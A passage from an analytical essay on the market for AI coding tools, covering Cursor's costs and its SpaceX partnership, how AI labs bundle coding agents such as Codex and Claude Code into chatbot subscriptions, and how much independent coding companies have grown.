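Composer saved $194 a month compared with Opus 4.7, but it saves only $102 compared with Opus 5.5, which is also a better model. An independent company must keep paying for training to stay competitive, while a lab can spread that cost over its chatbot and the other companies that buy its models. Grok 4.7, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX, saves only $13 because it costs more than twice as much as Opus 5.5 for text the model has already processed. Light users don't see this because Cursor's subscriptions include some Grok use.

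Training also made Cursor depend on a company with enough computers. SpaceX supplied them under a partnership announced in April 2026, four months before it completed its purchase of Cursor. So Cursor's attempt to depend less on Anthropic brought it closer to another lab. Smaller companies such as Cline and OpenCode are even less able to pay for training, though they can offer open models trained by others.

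Cursor had its own models to fall back on when OpenAI gave notice, but they hadn't stopped developers from leaving earlier in the year.

### Are the labs the new bundlers?

A Claude or ChatGPT subscription bought for the chatbot also includes a coding agent, much as Office came with Teams. The labs can therefore reach developers who already pay them for something else, as Microsoft does with Copilot.

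SpaceX has gone further than either of them. It sells Cursor in a single subscription with the Grok chatbot and the social network X. The cheapest version costs $8 a month and excludes rival models, even for developers who have their own API keys. This is close to tying, because customers on that plan can't use the editor's agent without using SpaceX's models. They can still pay $30 for a plan that allows Claude, or run Claude Code in a terminal.

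Inference costs give these bundles a weakness that Office didn't have. A developer who runs long tasks in Claude Code may use up the limits it shares with chat, and then have to stop chatting or pay for a larger plan. The labs' subscriptions make it easy to try an agent, but a company that relies on one all day will probably end up paying by usage.

But the labs have more control over competing coding tools than Microsoft had over Netscape. Microsoft could make Netscape's browser harder to find, but it didn't supply the technology that made the browser work. A lab supplies the model, which accounts for a large part of an independent coding tool's quality, and can delay the tool's access to the newest version. The tool's developer can avoid this control only if another lab has a model about as good.

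Developers can sometimes use OpenAI's bundle without switching to its software. JetBrains lets people use Codex in its editors with a ChatGPT subscription, so OpenAI can reach those developers without making an editor, and JetBrains keeps them as users. An independent tool that resells tokens doesn't get the same benefit, because customers who already subscribe to ChatGPT have to pay for AI twice.

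### Did ChatGPT's reach sell Codex?

Codex shows that bundling a product can do little when customers don't notice it. Paid ChatGPT plans had included Codex since 2025, yet in January 2026 only 27% of developers had heard of it, "despite the huge OpenAI brand behind it", as JetBrains put it. By mid-2026 awareness had reached 65%, and use at work had risen from 3% to 16%.

Greater awareness can't explain all of that growth. Between January and the middle of the year, the share of developers who knew of Codex rose from 27% to 65%, and the share of that group using it rose from about one in nine to one in four. Together, these changes brought usage to 16% of developers. Either change alone would have brought it to about 7%.

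ChatGPT and the product itself could each have contributed to both awareness of Codex and its higher rate of use. Developers talk about a better agent, which makes more people aware of it. A ChatGPT subscriber can also try Codex without paying again, which raises the rate even if the agent hasn't improved.

The timing doesn't separate the two causes either. Within a few days in early February 2026, OpenAI launched the desktop app, opened Codex to free accounts and released a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

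Other tools provide a rough comparison. Antigravity became much better known over the same months without gaining users, so a large company's promotion isn't enough by itself to attract them. A tool also doesn't need a popular chatbot to get noticed, since 42% of developers had heard of OpenCode, which has no large company behind it.

Improvements to the agent probably made Codex's growth possible, and ChatGPT probably made it much faster. Before February, Codex's inclusion in the subscription had attracted few developers. OpenAI could test this explanation by showing the promotion to a random half of ChatGPT's programming users and counting how many in each half still used Codex three months later. It may already have done so, but it hasn't published such a result.

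### Growth outside the labs

Other coding companies have kept growing despite the labs' bundles. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on coding tools from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI grew 2.9-fold in a year, to about $10 billion, though those companies' share of the market fell from roughly three-quarters to less than a third.

A company that nearly triples its sales can usually cover more of its fixed costs, so it is hard to argue that the labs have already foreclosed the market. But sales aren't profit, and when a tool resells Claude at the published price, the customer's whole payment counts as spending on the tool even though most of it goes to Anthropic. If independent companies passed on half of their revenue this way, $10 billion of sales would leave them $5 billion for staff, servers, training and profit.

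Not all of the $10 billion went to independent companies either, since it includes Cursor and the platform owners' tools. App builders such as Lovable also received some of it, and many of their customers don't write code and might never have considered Claude Code.
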